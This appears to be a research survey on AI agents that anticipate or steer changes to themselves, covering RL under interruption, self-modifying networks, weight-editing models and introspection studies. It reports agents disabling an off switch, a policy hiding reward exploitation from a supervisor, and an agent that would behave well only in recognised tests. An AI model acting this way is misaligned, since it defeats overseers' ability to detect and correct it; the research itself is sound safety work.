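Tewolde and colleagues tested several methods on 61 problems. A commercial solver that guarantees the best answer finished 28% of them within the time and computation limits. Gradient descent reached an equilibrium on 72%, and a method from poker research that adjusts each choice according to past regret did so on 90%. On the smaller problems in their main results that the solver finished, the faster methods also found the best strategy. But Tewolde and colleagues also constructed problems in which the faster methods settle on an answer arbitrarily far from the best. All these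 problems list every situation explicitly, so the results don't directly show how large neural networks would fare.

### Reasons to make an agent forget

Memory helps the driver, but developers sometimes have reasons to withhold it. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) notes that designers can build AI agents to forget certain information, which is hard to do with people. Tewolde and colleagues give the example of a medical system that looks for blood donors. People may share their health records more readily if the system forgets everyone it finds unsuitable, but it may then waste effort on the same unsuitable person twice.

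*Conditional Recall* considers players who can choose, before they act, to change what they will be able to distinguish later. An agent that can delete its own notes has this kind of option. Deleting a note doesn't change the agent's policy, but it leaves the agent unable to distinguish situations that it could have told apart before.

Forgetting also makes safety tests more informative. In one of Tewolde and colleagues' examples, an agent gets 10 for misbehaving after its developers deploy it and 1 for behaving well. Before deployment there may be up to two simulated tests, each with a probability of 80% if the agent has passed so far, and an agent that misbehaves in a test gets nothing. If the agent can't tell tests from deployment, it has to behave well with the same probability $g$ in both, and its expected payoff is

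$$(0.2 + 0.16g + 0.64g^2)(10 - 9g)$$

The agent gets 2 by always misbehaving and 1 by always behaving well. It does best by behaving well about 55% of the time, which gets it 2.43. The tests therefore improve its behaviour even though its goals are bad, and in many cases they catch it before deployment. If it could recognise the tests, it would pass every one, misbehave afterwards and get 10. External memory could help it recognise them, for instance if its notes recorded what earlier tests looked like.

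## Learned systems that anticipate or choose their own changes

The one-weight network could not block the update that its own action caused. A system that went through many such changes might learn to act in ways that prevent some and encourage others. Reinforcement learning sometimes produces such agents, depending on a detail of the algorithm that makes no difference in ordinary problems.

### When something overrides the agent's actions

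Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, started from the standard model of reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process. In this model, the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. They added a function

$$P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$$

which gives the probability that action $a$ actually happens in state $s$ when the agent's policy is $\pi$. Normally this is just the probability that $\pi$ gives to $a$. Here it can be anything, and it can depend on what $\pi$ would do in other states. The function can therefore represent a supervisor who interrupts the agent, a faulty motor, or damage that the agent has done to itself.

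The agents keep a table $Q(s,a)$ of the long-run value of each action in each state. When action $a$ happens in state $s$, brings reward $r$ and leads to state $s'$, the agent moves $Q(s,a)$ towards a target:

| Algorithm | Target | Next action $a'$ |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$ | The one with the highest value |
| Virtual Sarsa | $r + \gamma Q(s',a')$ | One that the agent's policy picks |
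| Empirical Sarsa | $r + \gamma Q(s',a')$ | The one that really happens |

If nothing interferes with the agent's actions, Q-learning, Virtual Sarsa and Empirical Sarsa can all find the best policy. Langlois and Everitt proved that, with interference, Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa converge to the policy that would be best without it, provided that every action keeps happening in every state. Both compute their learning targets as if the agent's next choice will take effect. Empirical Sarsa accounts for later interference, but not for interference with the action it is choosing now, and in some problems it has no policy to converge to. The paper also covers evolution strategies, which try out whole policies and favour those that get more reward, so they respond to anything that affects the total reward.

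In one test environment, an agent on its way to a goal can drink some whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves are random. Suppose the goal is worth 10, the whisky is worth 1, and a drunk agent reaches the goal half the time. A Q-learning agent values drinking at 11, because its estimate is calculated as if it will keep choosing its own moves, so it drinks. An Empirical Sarsa agent's estimate includes the random moves, so it values drinking at 6 and abstains. These learning agents differ in the same way as the ignorant and realistic value functions of Everitt and colleagues.

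In another environment, a supervisor may stop the agent unless the agent first disables the off switch. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the switch alone, while Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies disabled it. Each algorithm therefore behaved well in one environment and badly in the other. Designers can sometimes get good behavior in both by recording the action the agent chose instead of the action that was carried out. The whisky's effects then count as part of the environment, and Q-learning learns to avoid the whisky.

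In a third environment, a supervisor inspects the agent's policy. The agent chooses between doing a task in simulation and doing it for real, but one time in ten it is given the other one. Completing the task honestly gives a reward of 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting a flaw in the reward gives 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. When the agent enters the real task, the supervisor checks what its policy would do in simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor ends the real attempt and the agent receives a penalty of 3. The average rewards below follow from these values.

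| | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 |
| An honest policy | Reality | Completes | Completes | 1.8 |

Each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 training runs. Langlois and Everitt argue that the designers should prefer the agents with the lowest reward, because those agents make the flaw obvious to the supervisor, while the evolved policy hides it. The evolved policy does not forecast what the supervisor will do. Evolution strategies found it only because policies that behaved well in simulation and badly in reality received more reward. A model with enough general knowledge might also realise that its answers affect its training, and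 choose them accordingly.

### When the environment responds to the policy

Sometimes the agent's actions take effect as chosen, but the rest of the world reacts to its policy. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, give the example of a self-driving car whose developers choose at random each day between careful and assertive driving. Other drivers don't know which style the car is using that day, so they treat it the same way in both cases, and careful driving performs better. But once every such car is careful and everybody knows it, other drivers start cutting in front of them.

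The paper's model lets the rewards and the next state depend on the whole policy $\pi$ as well as on the action. Its name for this, a Newcomblike decision process, comes from Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor fills a box according to what the agent is disposed to do. Bell and colleagues compare the car to that problem, so we can use their payoffs for it. Let $p$ be the probability that the car's policy gives to assertive driving. Then

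- assertive driving pays 10 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0, which averages $10p$
- careful driving pays 15 with probability $p$ and otherwise 5, which averages $5 + 10p$

Whatever the policy, careful driving pays 5 more on any given day. But the average reward of the policy is

$$p \cdot 10p + (1-p)(5+10p) = 5 + 5p$$

so a car that is always assertive earns 10 and a car that is always careful earns 5.

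Bell and colleagues borrow a term from philosophy to explain which policy a learner ends up with. Suppose the agent's policy is $\pi$, and $q_\pi(a \mid s)$ is the expected discounted reward of taking action $a$ in state $s$ under that policy. The policy is *ratifiable* (they call this strong ratifiability) if every action it ever takes in a state has the highest value $q_\pi(a \mid s)$ of the actions available there. In the car's case, only "always careful" is ratifiable.

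An agent that learns the values of actions, as Q-learning does, can converge only to ratifiable policies:

1. Suppose the policy settles on some $\pi$, and the agent still tries every action now and then.
2. The environment responds to the policy, so it settles too, and the agent's table of values approaches the true values $q_\pi$.
3. If $\pi$ regularly took an action that was worse than another, the table would eventually show this.
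4. The agent increasingly takes only the actions with the highest values in its table, so it would stop taking the worse one. Its policy would then not have settled on $\pi$.

If the car's learner converges, it therefore converges to "always careful", which has the lowest average reward of any policy. The action values in its table are correct as long as the policy stays the same, but they don't show what would happen if the policy changed. If the learner stops exploring early enough, it can by luck get stuck on "always assertive" and earn a higher average reward.

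Policy-gradient methods, used in the previous section's worked update, make the same mistake. They treat the reward as if it depended only on the action, so on average they lower $p$, following a slope of $10p - (5+10p) = -5$, when the true slope of the average reward is $+5$. A method that compared whole policies, and gave other drivers time to react to each one, would raise $p$.

A ratifiable policy can also be the best one. In another of Bell and colleagues' examples, Death has predicted which city the agent will be in tomorrow. If the agent goes to Aleppo with probability $p$, the average reward is $10p$ for staying in Damascus and $10 - 5p$ for going to Aleppo. The only ratifiable policy is $p = 2/3$, where these rewards are equal. It is also the best policy, with an average reward of 6.67. An agent that nearly always takes the action with the highest value can't settle on such a mixture,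 so its policy never converges. Agents reliably found the mixture when they gave higher-valued actions only slightly more probability at first and increased that preference slowly.

The fixed-point theorem behind reflective oracles also shows that a ratifiable policy exists whenever the environment responds continuously to the policy, but a learner may not find it. Bell and colleagues constructed a problem with three actions in which learning pushes the agent away from the only ratifiable policy. They also had agents play rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that copied their probabilities, with 1 for a win and −10 for a loss. The agents' policies cycled, though the researchers could not prove that this always happens.

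Bell and colleagues suggest learning the value of each policy directly, instead of the value of each action under the current policy. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) follows up their work with an agent for small Newcomb-like problems. The agent's beliefs can leave some probabilities unspecified, and it plans to maximize the lowest expected reward that those beliefs allow.

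### A network that rewrites itself as it runs

In all these cases, an outside algorithm changes the policy, but some networks change their own weights. Jürgen Schmidhuber described the first such network in 1992 and 1993. It had special outputs for selecting one of its weights by its binary number and changing it, and inputs for reading its weights. Ren and colleagues note that Schmidhuber's group later added a check called the success-story algorithm, which could undo self-modifications if the agent's reward did not keep growing faster in the long run.

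Changing one weight at a time is slow. Irie, Schlag and colleagues (2022), in *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself*, found a more practical design. At each step $t$, the weight matrix $W_{t-1}$ reads an input $x_t$ and does the following:

$$y_t,\ k_t,\ q_t,\ \beta_t = W_{t-1}\,\phi(x_t)$$

$$\bar{v}_t = W_{t-1}\,\phi(k_t), \qquad v_t = W_{t-1}\,\phi(q_t)$$

$$W_t = W_{t-1} + \sigma(\beta_t)\,(v_t - \bar{v}_t)\otimes\phi(k_t)$$

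The function $\phi$ turns a list of numbers into positive numbers that add up to 1, and $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The operation $\otimes$ multiplies every entry of one list by every entry of another, which gives a grid of changes the same size as $W$.

The first line produces the ordinary output $y_t$ and three values that control the update, a key $k_t$, a query $q_t$ and a learning rate $\beta_t$. The second line computes the matrix's current responses to the key and the query. The third changes the matrix so that its response to the key moves towards its response to the query. Suppose there are two inputs, $\phi(k_t)$ is almost exactly $(1, 0)$, $\phi(q_t)$ is almost exactly $(0, 1)$ and $\sigma(\beta_t)$ is 0.5. The update then moves the first column of the matrix halfway towards the second, so a row that contained 4 and 8 now contains 6 and 8.

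The rows that produce the key, the query and the learning rate are part of the same matrix, so each update can change how the network makes later updates. Earlier designs used one network to program another, and sometimes a third to program the second, but the weights at the top always stayed fixed. Here no weights stay fixed during a run, and gradient descent trains only the initial matrix $W_0$. On the wide view of the agent, $W_0$ and the history of inputs determine everything that follows, so the agent still has a single policy.

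Irie and colleagues tested whether these changes were useful. When a stream of images switched without warning from handwritten characters to photographs, the self-modifying network classified 53.3% of the photographs correctly. A similar design, in which fixed weights program changing ones, classified 50.4% correctly. On new levels of six video games, the self-modifying network scored 20.0 and a version without self-modification scored 15.3. The design with fixed programming weights scored 18.6, and the difference between it and the self-modifying network is within the spread between runs.

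The network calculates each update and applies it at once, without predicting its effects, and no gate can reject it. Those effects influenced the network beforehand, during training, when gradient descent adjusted $W_0$ according to the errors or rewards that followed the updates. This works only as far as later situations resemble those in training. Irie and colleagues point out that nothing guarantees the network's changes will keep serving its original objective.

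Later work has extended the idea to larger networks. *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms* (2023) replaced the attention layers of a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, with matrices of this type. *Nested Learning* (2025) describes networks with several memories, each of which generates the values it will learn to store. *VisionHOPE* (2026) adapts this approach to image recognition and controls the size of each self-update, because unrestricted updates were unstable. The networks in *Hypernetworks That Evolve Themselves* (2025) instead change the weights of copies of themselves, and gradient-free evolution replaces training.

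### Models that write their own training data

A language model has far too many weights to set this way at every step, but it can write text that a training program then uses to change them. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called SEAL that does this. Given a passage, the model writes a "self-edit", in this case a list of things that follow from the passage. A standard training program then fine-tunes the model on the passage and the list. The aim is for the model to answer questions about the passage later without seeing it.

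The model learns to write good self-edits through two loops. In what follows, $\theta$ denotes the model's weights, $C$ the passage and $\tau$ the questions about the passage.

1. The model reads $C$ and writes several self-edits.
2. In the inner loop, the training program fine-tunes a separate copy of the model on each one, which gives new weights $\theta'$.
3. Each copy answers $\tau$ without the passage, and the copy with the most correct answers shows which self-edit was best.
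4. In the outer loop, the training program fine-tunes the original model to make the best self-edits more likely.

Zweiger and colleagues used 50 passages in each of two rounds, with five self-edits per passage. Testing each self-edit took 30 to 45 seconds, so the 250 tests in a round would take two to three hours if run one after another. The table shows the percentage of correct answers afterwards for models that learned one passage at a time and models that learned 200 passages together.

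| Fine-tuning data | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| The passage only | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| Passage and the untrained model's self-edits | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| Passage and text by GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| Passage and SEAL's self-edits | 47.0 | 43.8 |

In a second experiment, a small model chose how to vary the examples in a visual puzzle and how to train on them. After the outer loop had trained the model, 72.5% of its self-edits led to a correct solution, up from 20%. The researchers had picked puzzles that the model could solve with suitable fine-tuning and used only eight for testing, so the result mainly shows that a model can learn to choose good settings.

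Training rewards SEAL for the effects of its changes but does not require it to predict them. The effect of a self-edit depends on the current weights, which are too large to put in the context window. Zweiger and colleagues therefore describe the state of the learning problem as $(C, \theta)$, the task context and the weights, while the model sees only $C$. SEAL learns only which kinds of text have tended to work, and this knowledge can go out of date as the weights change.

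The reward also covers only the current passage. When the researchers applied one self-edit after another, the model gradually forgot earlier passages. A realistic agent that valued its older knowledge would count this loss against each edit, but SEAL's training did not penalize it.

Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consolidating Language Models*, put the loss into the reward. Their model reads a passage and names up to ten of its own layers, and the training program changes only those. The reward is

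$$r = u - \lambda f$$

where $u$ is the accuracy on the new passage, $f$ is the average drop in accuracy on earlier ones, and $\lambda$ sets how much forgetting matters. With $\lambda = 1$, a choice of layers that gives 50% accuracy on the new passage and costs 10 points on the old ones earns 0.40. Another that gives 45% and costs 2 points earns 0.43, so it wins.

Unlike SEAL, this system keeps each change during training, so the model that chooses layers for the tenth passage has already been changed by its nine earlier choices. After 50 passages, the training program returns to the weights from before the first passage and adjusts them so that the model and its successors make better choices along the whole sequence. The resulting models learned more and forgot less than models that simply trained on each passage in turn. In training, the system tried ten choices per passage and kept the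 best, but in the final tests the model made one choice and the system applied it unchecked.

People still decided what form SEAL's self-edits took. In *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation*, Cheong, Cong and colleagues (2026) let the model invent the instructions for writing its training data and choose some of the training settings. The model's best result was 45.1% accuracy, compared with 50.3% for a simple human-written instruction to rewrite the passage in a few different ways. The model soon began to repeat much the same instructions. Showing it a record of its best and worst earlier attempts helped at first, but could make it start repeating itself even sooner.

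### Models that edit their weights directly

In SEAL and its successors, gradient descent still determines how each weight changes. In two studies from November 2026, models write and test changes to their own weights without gradient descent, much as coding agents write and test changes to their own files.

In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave a model with 27 billion weights access to a copy of itself. In each session, it could run code to read and change the copy's weights. It also had 20 chances per session to run the model, either to compare the edited and unedited versions on the same problems or to look at their internal activations. The software blocked gradients and training.

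In one session, the model learned that 80.5% of its answers to mathematics problems hit the length limit, while 96% of the answers it finished were correct. It concluded that its reasoning was sound but that it didn't know when to stop. It then averaged its activations over 20 answers that finished and 20 that did not, took the direction $u$ from one average to the other, and edited two matrices in an early layer:

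$$W \leftarrow W - 0.05\,uu^{\top}W$$

This reduces the matrix's output along $u$ by 5%, for instance from 2.00 to 1.90, and leaves everything else unchanged. Accuracy on new problems rose from 57.2% to 58.3%.

In a later series of eight sessions, the software also tested each edit on problems the model couldn't see, and the model then decided whether to submit it. The model withdrew in five sessions and submitted an edit in the other three. The best of these edits raised accuracy by 6.6 points. It increased one setting by the same amount in every layer of a certain type, and fewer answers ran out of space. At least part of the gain therefore came from finishing more answers rather than from better mathematics. Each session started from the original weights, so the sessions did not build on one another.

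This model tries to predict the effects of its changes, but not very well. In the session with the 5% edit, its first attempts all made things worse, and it found the final edit by testing. In another experiment, the researchers took a copy of the model and replaced eight rows of one matrix with noise, after which the copy solved nothing. The undamaged model correctly identified the faulty matrix from a weight 1,397 times the typical size. It then limited extreme weights in that matrix and 19 others, which raised accuracy to 33%. Limiting them in the faulty matrix alone would have given 55%, close to the original 58.5%.

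Smaller models from the same family did much worse. The smallest made no edit, and the two middle ones added random noise to their weights. One of those submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. The LessWrong commenter expected this of an agent without a good model of self-modification.

In *Recursive Self-Editing*, Zhang and Li (2026) let a model's changes to itself accumulate. In each generation, their 27-billion-weight model wrote up to eight candidate edits in separate sessions. It could compare its activations on problems it got right with those on problems it got wrong, and could check with little compute whether an edit made known correct answers more probable. The system then tested every candidate on 500 hidden problems, with four answers to each. It installed the best candidate if that candidate beat the current model, and the edited model wrote the next generation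 of edits. Nobody trained the model to write better edits, but it could look up what had happened to earlier ones.

Over five generations, accuracy on the gate's problems rose from 73.95% to 76.45%. The four accepted edits added 1.2, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.7 points, and no candidate passed in the fifth generation. The third gain was only two more correct answers out of 2,000, which could easily be chance. The gate also used the same 500 problems every time and kept the best of several candidates, which favours edits that happened to suit those problems. On 500 other problems not used for selection, accuracy rose by 1.45 points, or 29 more correct answers out of 2,000.

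## What trained networks can know about themselves

The models that edited their own weights could read them through code. Without such a tool, a network has access to its weights only in the sense that it computes with them, and it isn't obvious what could serve as its self-description.

A network could know its present behaviour without knowing that training had changed it, and it could know both without being able to predict what the next update will do. For example, the one-weight network's first reward raised its probability of taking action 1 at $x=2$ from 0.50 to 0.73, and a second reward like it would raise this to 0.85. An agent that evaluates changes to itself needs to make that kind of prediction, but most experiments have tested only knowledge of present behaviour.

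### A network that outputs its own weights

In *Neural Network Quine* (2018), Chang and Lipson tried to build a network that reproduces itself as a quine does. A network can't output all its weights at once, because it has far more weights than outputs. If the last layer turns 100 numbers into 50 outputs, that layer alone has 5,000 weights. Their network therefore outputs one weight at a time. Its input is a coordinate that identifies one of its weights, and its output is supposed to be that weight's value.

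The coordinate is a list with a 1 in one position and a 0 in every other. A plain number wouldn't work well, because a network tends to give similar outputs for 5,000 and 5,001, while neighbouring weights can be very different. But the list has to be as long as the number of weights, and connecting it to a layer of 100 units takes 100 connections for each weight. If those connections were weights too, the network would always have more to describe than it had coordinates for. Chang and Lipson set them at random, kept them fixed and left them out of the description. Their network outputs 20,100 weights but also depends on about two million fixed numbers that it never outputs. (A short program could regenerate those numbers, much as a Python quine relies on an interpreter that it doesn't print.)

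Training reduces the total squared error

$$L = \sum_c \left(f_\theta(c) - \theta_c\right)^2$$

where $\theta_c$ is the weight at coordinate $c$ and $f_\theta(c)$ is the network's output for it. Every update that improves the outputs also changes the weights they are supposed to match, so the target keeps moving. The best results came from alternating gradient descent with a step called regeneration, which replaces each weight with the network's own output for it.

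| | Total squared error | Typical error per weight |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90.16 | 0.067 |
| Gradient descent alone | 32.10 | 0.040 |
| Gradient descent and regeneration | 0.86 | 0.0065 |

Regeneration alone drives all the weights towards zero. A network whose weights are all zero outputs zero for each weight, so it is a perfect quine but has no other use. When gradient descent was run between regenerations, the weights kept ordinary sizes, but the copy was only approximate, whereas the recursion theorem guarantees that programs can have an exact copy of themselves.

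Chang and Lipson then trained a network of almost the same design to both copy itself and recognise handwritten digits. It got 90.41% of the digits right, compared with 96.33% for an identical network that only had to recognise digits. It also copied itself poorly, and its copying error grew as training improved its digit recognition.

Even an exact list of its weights wouldn't let Chang and Lipson's network predict its own behavior, because no part of the network uses the weights it outputs. A program, by contrast, can run its own source code on a new input.

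### Why complete self-access is hard

Zhang and colleagues argue that current language models lack complete access to themselves, partly because they have far too many weights to fit in the context window. The model that repaired a damaged copy of itself had 27 billion weights. At one token per weight, these would fill a million-token window 27,000 times. Zhang and colleagues add that weights are numerical, so a network could represent them only approximately, and the errors would compound with each round of self-reference. This fairly describes Chang and Lipson's network, but not every system that contains a network, because software stores each weight as a fixed number of bits that an ordinary program can copy exactly.

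The argument from size is stronger, but Zhang and colleagues concede that a description need not copy every weight. "Heats below 20 degrees" completely describes the behaviour of the thermostat network. The model that found the damaged matrix did so by noticing one unusually large number, without reading 27 billion others into its context. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a system could keep a "self-card", a file in which it logs its abilities and typical failures. They warn that a change based on such a summary may cause problems in whatever the summary leaves out.

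Their next reason concerns computation. A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers, so the number of sequential steps it can take in one pass doesn't grow with the difficulty of the problem. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2023 that, under realistic limits on numerical precision, one pass can compute only what a certain class of shallow circuits can. A network that had to simulate all its own layers in one pass would have no layers left to use the result.

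Written reasoning partly overcomes this limit, because each new token adds another pass through the layers. Zhang and colleagues reply that such reasoning works on text and not on the weights. This objection matters less for present behaviour than they suggest. Every pass already uses the weights, so a model can find out how it would answer a question by answering it and reading the answer. This method can't show how a proposed change to the weights would affect its answers, because the model can't produce answers with weights it doesn't have yet.

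A model's statements about itself may come from its training text. A model that writes "I am uncertain" may be repeating what people usually write in similar situations. The statement could still be true, so its accuracy alone doesn't show where it came from. The usual test is whether an outsider with the same information can describe the model equally accurately.

*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) applies this test to temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words. A model writes a sentence and judges whether its own temperature was high or low, and other models judge the same sentence. According to Zhang and colleagues, models were no more accurate about themselves than about others. But the test is hard to pass because the software applies the temperature after the network has calculated its probabilities, so the setting reaches the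 network only through the words that come out. A model's one advantage would be that it could compare those words with the probabilities it had given them.

### Predicting one's own answers

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models to predict properties of answers they had not given. For example, a model had to predict the second letter of the answer it would give if asked to continue a certain sequence of animals. The researchers checked each prediction by running the model separately on the original question. They did not allow written reasoning, so the model couldn't write out the answer and look at it.

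Before fine-tuning, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on kinds of question not in the training data. For comparison, they fine-tuned other models on the same examples of the first model's behaviour.

| Model whose answers are predicted | Accuracy of the model itself | Accuracy of the other model |
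|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 70B) |

Each model predicts itself better than the other model predicts it, so the advantage can't be due to one model being better at prediction in general. More training data didn't close the gap either, as GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2%.

The models also learned something about their own probabilities. A model that answers "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10% should give "a" a probability of 0.7 as the second letter of its answer. The training examples contained only the most likely answer, yet training on its own behaviour cut Llama's average error in such probabilities from 23.0 points to 8.7. Training to predict another model reduced the error only to 21.3.

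Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates itself within a single pass, with earlier layers working out the answer and later layers extracting its second letter. This would explain why the models failed when the answer was long. They couldn't predict the name of the main character in a story they would write, or how long a response would be. They were also no better than other models at predicting whether they would change their answer when a user questioned it. Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted it about Llama with 76.5%.

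Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, raise another possibility. Llama and GPT-4o differ in many ways, and a model may predict itself better than a very different model can, even without introspecting. It is better to compare a model with a nearly identical one. Their 21 open models, with 1.5 to 405 billion weights, include some that differ only in the random numbers from which training started.

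For a pair of sentences such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps", they measured a model's preference in two ways. The direct measure compares the probabilities that the model gives to the two sentences. The other comes from its answer when someone asks which sentence is better. If model A has special access to itself, then for any other model B, even a near twin,

$$\mathrm{corr}(\text{A's answers},\ \text{A's probabilities}) > \mathrm{corr}(\text{A's answers},\ \text{B's probabilities})$$

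Song and colleagues found no such advantage in judgements of grammar once they accounted for how similar the models were. Even within a single model, the correlation between answers and probabilities never exceeded 0.25. A second experiment, on choosing the next word in ordinary and nonsensical text, gave the same result.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Song and colleagues did no fine-tuning, and Binder's models also failed without it. A model could also judge well which sentence is better English while ignoring its own probabilities. Song and colleagues' result is therefore strong evidence that models don't consult those probabilities by default, but weaker evidence that they couldn't learn to. Binder and colleagues never trained a near twin, so similarity may account for part of the gap they found. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, calls the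 evidence for privileged access mixed.

### How often, across many situations

An agent deciding whether to keep a change needs to know how often it will act in certain ways, not just a detail of one answer. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested whether nine models, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, could predict these rates. They used nine sets of behavioural tests, including tests of giving up a correct answer under pressure, exploiting flaws in a reward and breaking rules while using tools. Each set has many conditions, such as the school and university subjects in the test of giving up correct answers. The models predicted their rate in each condition, and the researchers calculated the correlation between the predicted and measured rates.

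| Information provided | Model predicting itself | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 (same question about AI agents in general) |
| The model's measured rates in other conditions | 0.19 | 0.28 (another model with the same record) |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 (same question about AI agents in general) |

More information improved predictions of a model's behaviour, but asking the model about "you" did not. With the exact questions provided, the average of other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better than its own answers did, with a correlation of 0.35. The most accurate method tested was averaging the other models' measured behaviour (0.53), which uses no self-reports.

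On some of the tests, the models behaved so alike that there was almost nothing individual for them to know. On two sets of tool-using tasks, however, they differed widely in which situations led them to break the rules. Their predictions on those tasks were poor, but this may partly be because the tasks are long and the models saw only how they began. A model's own predictions did add a little to what could be inferred about it from the other models' behaviour, though this may only mean that it read the questions well.

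The word "you" did have one clear effect. When a high rate would be harmful, models that had only a description estimated their own rate at 15 percentage points below their estimate for AI agents in general. A model's assurance that it wouldn't do something is therefore poor evidence of how it would act.

Larger models did not do noticeably better. Written reasoning improved the predictions that two of the three frontier models made about themselves when they saw the exact questions, but it improved their predictions about AI agents in general just as much. The reasoning apparently helped them work through the questions without adding to what they knew about themselves.

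Blandfort and Pawar suggest how to reconcile their results with Binder's. When a network predicts the second letter of its answer, it computes something that letter depends on in the same pass. No single pass contains a rate over hundreds of situations, so fine-tuning can't simply connect that rate to the output. If this is right, a model could find its rate by running itself many times and counting, as an outside tester would.

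### Describing what training has changed

According to Song and colleagues, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to act in certain ways, such as writing insecure code, then asked them about their behaviour, and the models could describe it ("The code I write is insecure"). Zhang and colleagues report that such models could also describe their appetite for risk and the hidden triggers that set off a trained behaviour. They cite a 2026 study by Vaugrante and others in which misaligned models rated themselves as more harmful, consistent with how they acted.

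Song and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation for this than a network reading its own updated policy. The text on which the models first trained may already have connected insecure code with descriptions of insecure code. Training a model to produce one would then make it more likely to produce the other. Similarly, a reward at $x=1$ changed the one-weight network's behaviour at $x=2$. Bozoukov and others found that a single direction in the activations can capture how a model reports its trained behaviour, which fits this account (mentioned in Lederman and Mahowald, 2026, *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*).

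An accurate self-description that arises as a side effect is still useful, but it is less dependable. The same reward moved the one-weight network's behaviour at $x=-1$ in the opposite direction, and a model's self-description could likewise move the wrong way.

Binder and colleagues tested whether a model's self-predictions change when its behaviour does. They took a version of GPT-4o that they had already trained to predict itself and fine-tuned it on 1,000 answers by another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. None of these examples asked the model about itself. The fine-tuning also changed some of its answers to other questions. On those questions, its predictions matched the new answers more often (35.4% of the time) than the old ones (21.7%), and the rest matched neither.

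Training a model on facts about itself can make those facts out of date. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of their own measured behaviour. The models became better at the specific kind of prediction they had practised, but the training also changed their behaviour, so their predictions partly described the models as they were before training. Chang and Lipson's network had the same problem, because its target changed as it trained. Several rounds of measuring and retraining might make the description match the behaviour, provided that each round changed the behaviour less than the one before.

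None of this is knowledge of a past change. "The code I write is insecure" is equally true of a model that has always written insecure code. The model would need a record of the earlier version to report that its code used to be better.

### Noticing a change as it happens

Researchers can also change a network's activations while it is running. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, asked whether Anthropic's models would notice. To obtain a pattern for the concept "bread", Lindsey recorded a model's activations when someone asked it to talk about bread and subtracted its average activations for other words. The test then went as follows:

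1. The prompt explained that researchers could insert thoughts into the model, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about.
2. On some trials, Lindsey added the pattern to the activations at one layer.
3. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an inserted thought before it had used the word, and then named the right concept.

The third condition prevents the model from working out the answer by reading its own text. With the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an insertion, it never claimed to detect one. The inserted patterns produced no extra yes answers to unrelated questions, so a general tendency to say yes doesn't explain the successes. But when the prompt only asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining insertions, 2 of 50 responses suggested that it had noticed.

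In another experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word such as "bread" into the model's reply and then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model normally called the word an accident. When Lindsey also added the pattern for "bread" to the model's activations from before that reply, the model said it had meant the word. Its account of what it had intended therefore depended partly on its earlier internal state, and someone who altered that state could make the account false.

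Lederman and Mahowald repeated the first experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Among coherent answers, Qwen detected insertions up to 53.9% of the time and Llama up to 31.7%, depending on the layer. The models named the right concept much less often, at most 13.9% and 12.9% of the time, respectively. When Qwen named a wrong concept, that concept was "apple" three times out of four, whatever the researchers had inserted. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is.

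Even the detection results should be partly discounted, because Qwen also said yes to unrelated questions. At a layer and strength where it did well, it claimed 29% of the time to feel as if it had hands, and 16.3% of the time it agreed that Donald Trump was inserting thoughts into a cow. It said yes to the detection question more often than to these, so part of the effect remains. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports a similar difficulty with insertions made earlier in a conversation. These insertions raised the probability of a correct "yes" by as much as 39.1 percentage points, but they also shifted the answers to confusing factual questions by up to 25.8 points, and in several conditions the answers to the confusing questions shifted more.

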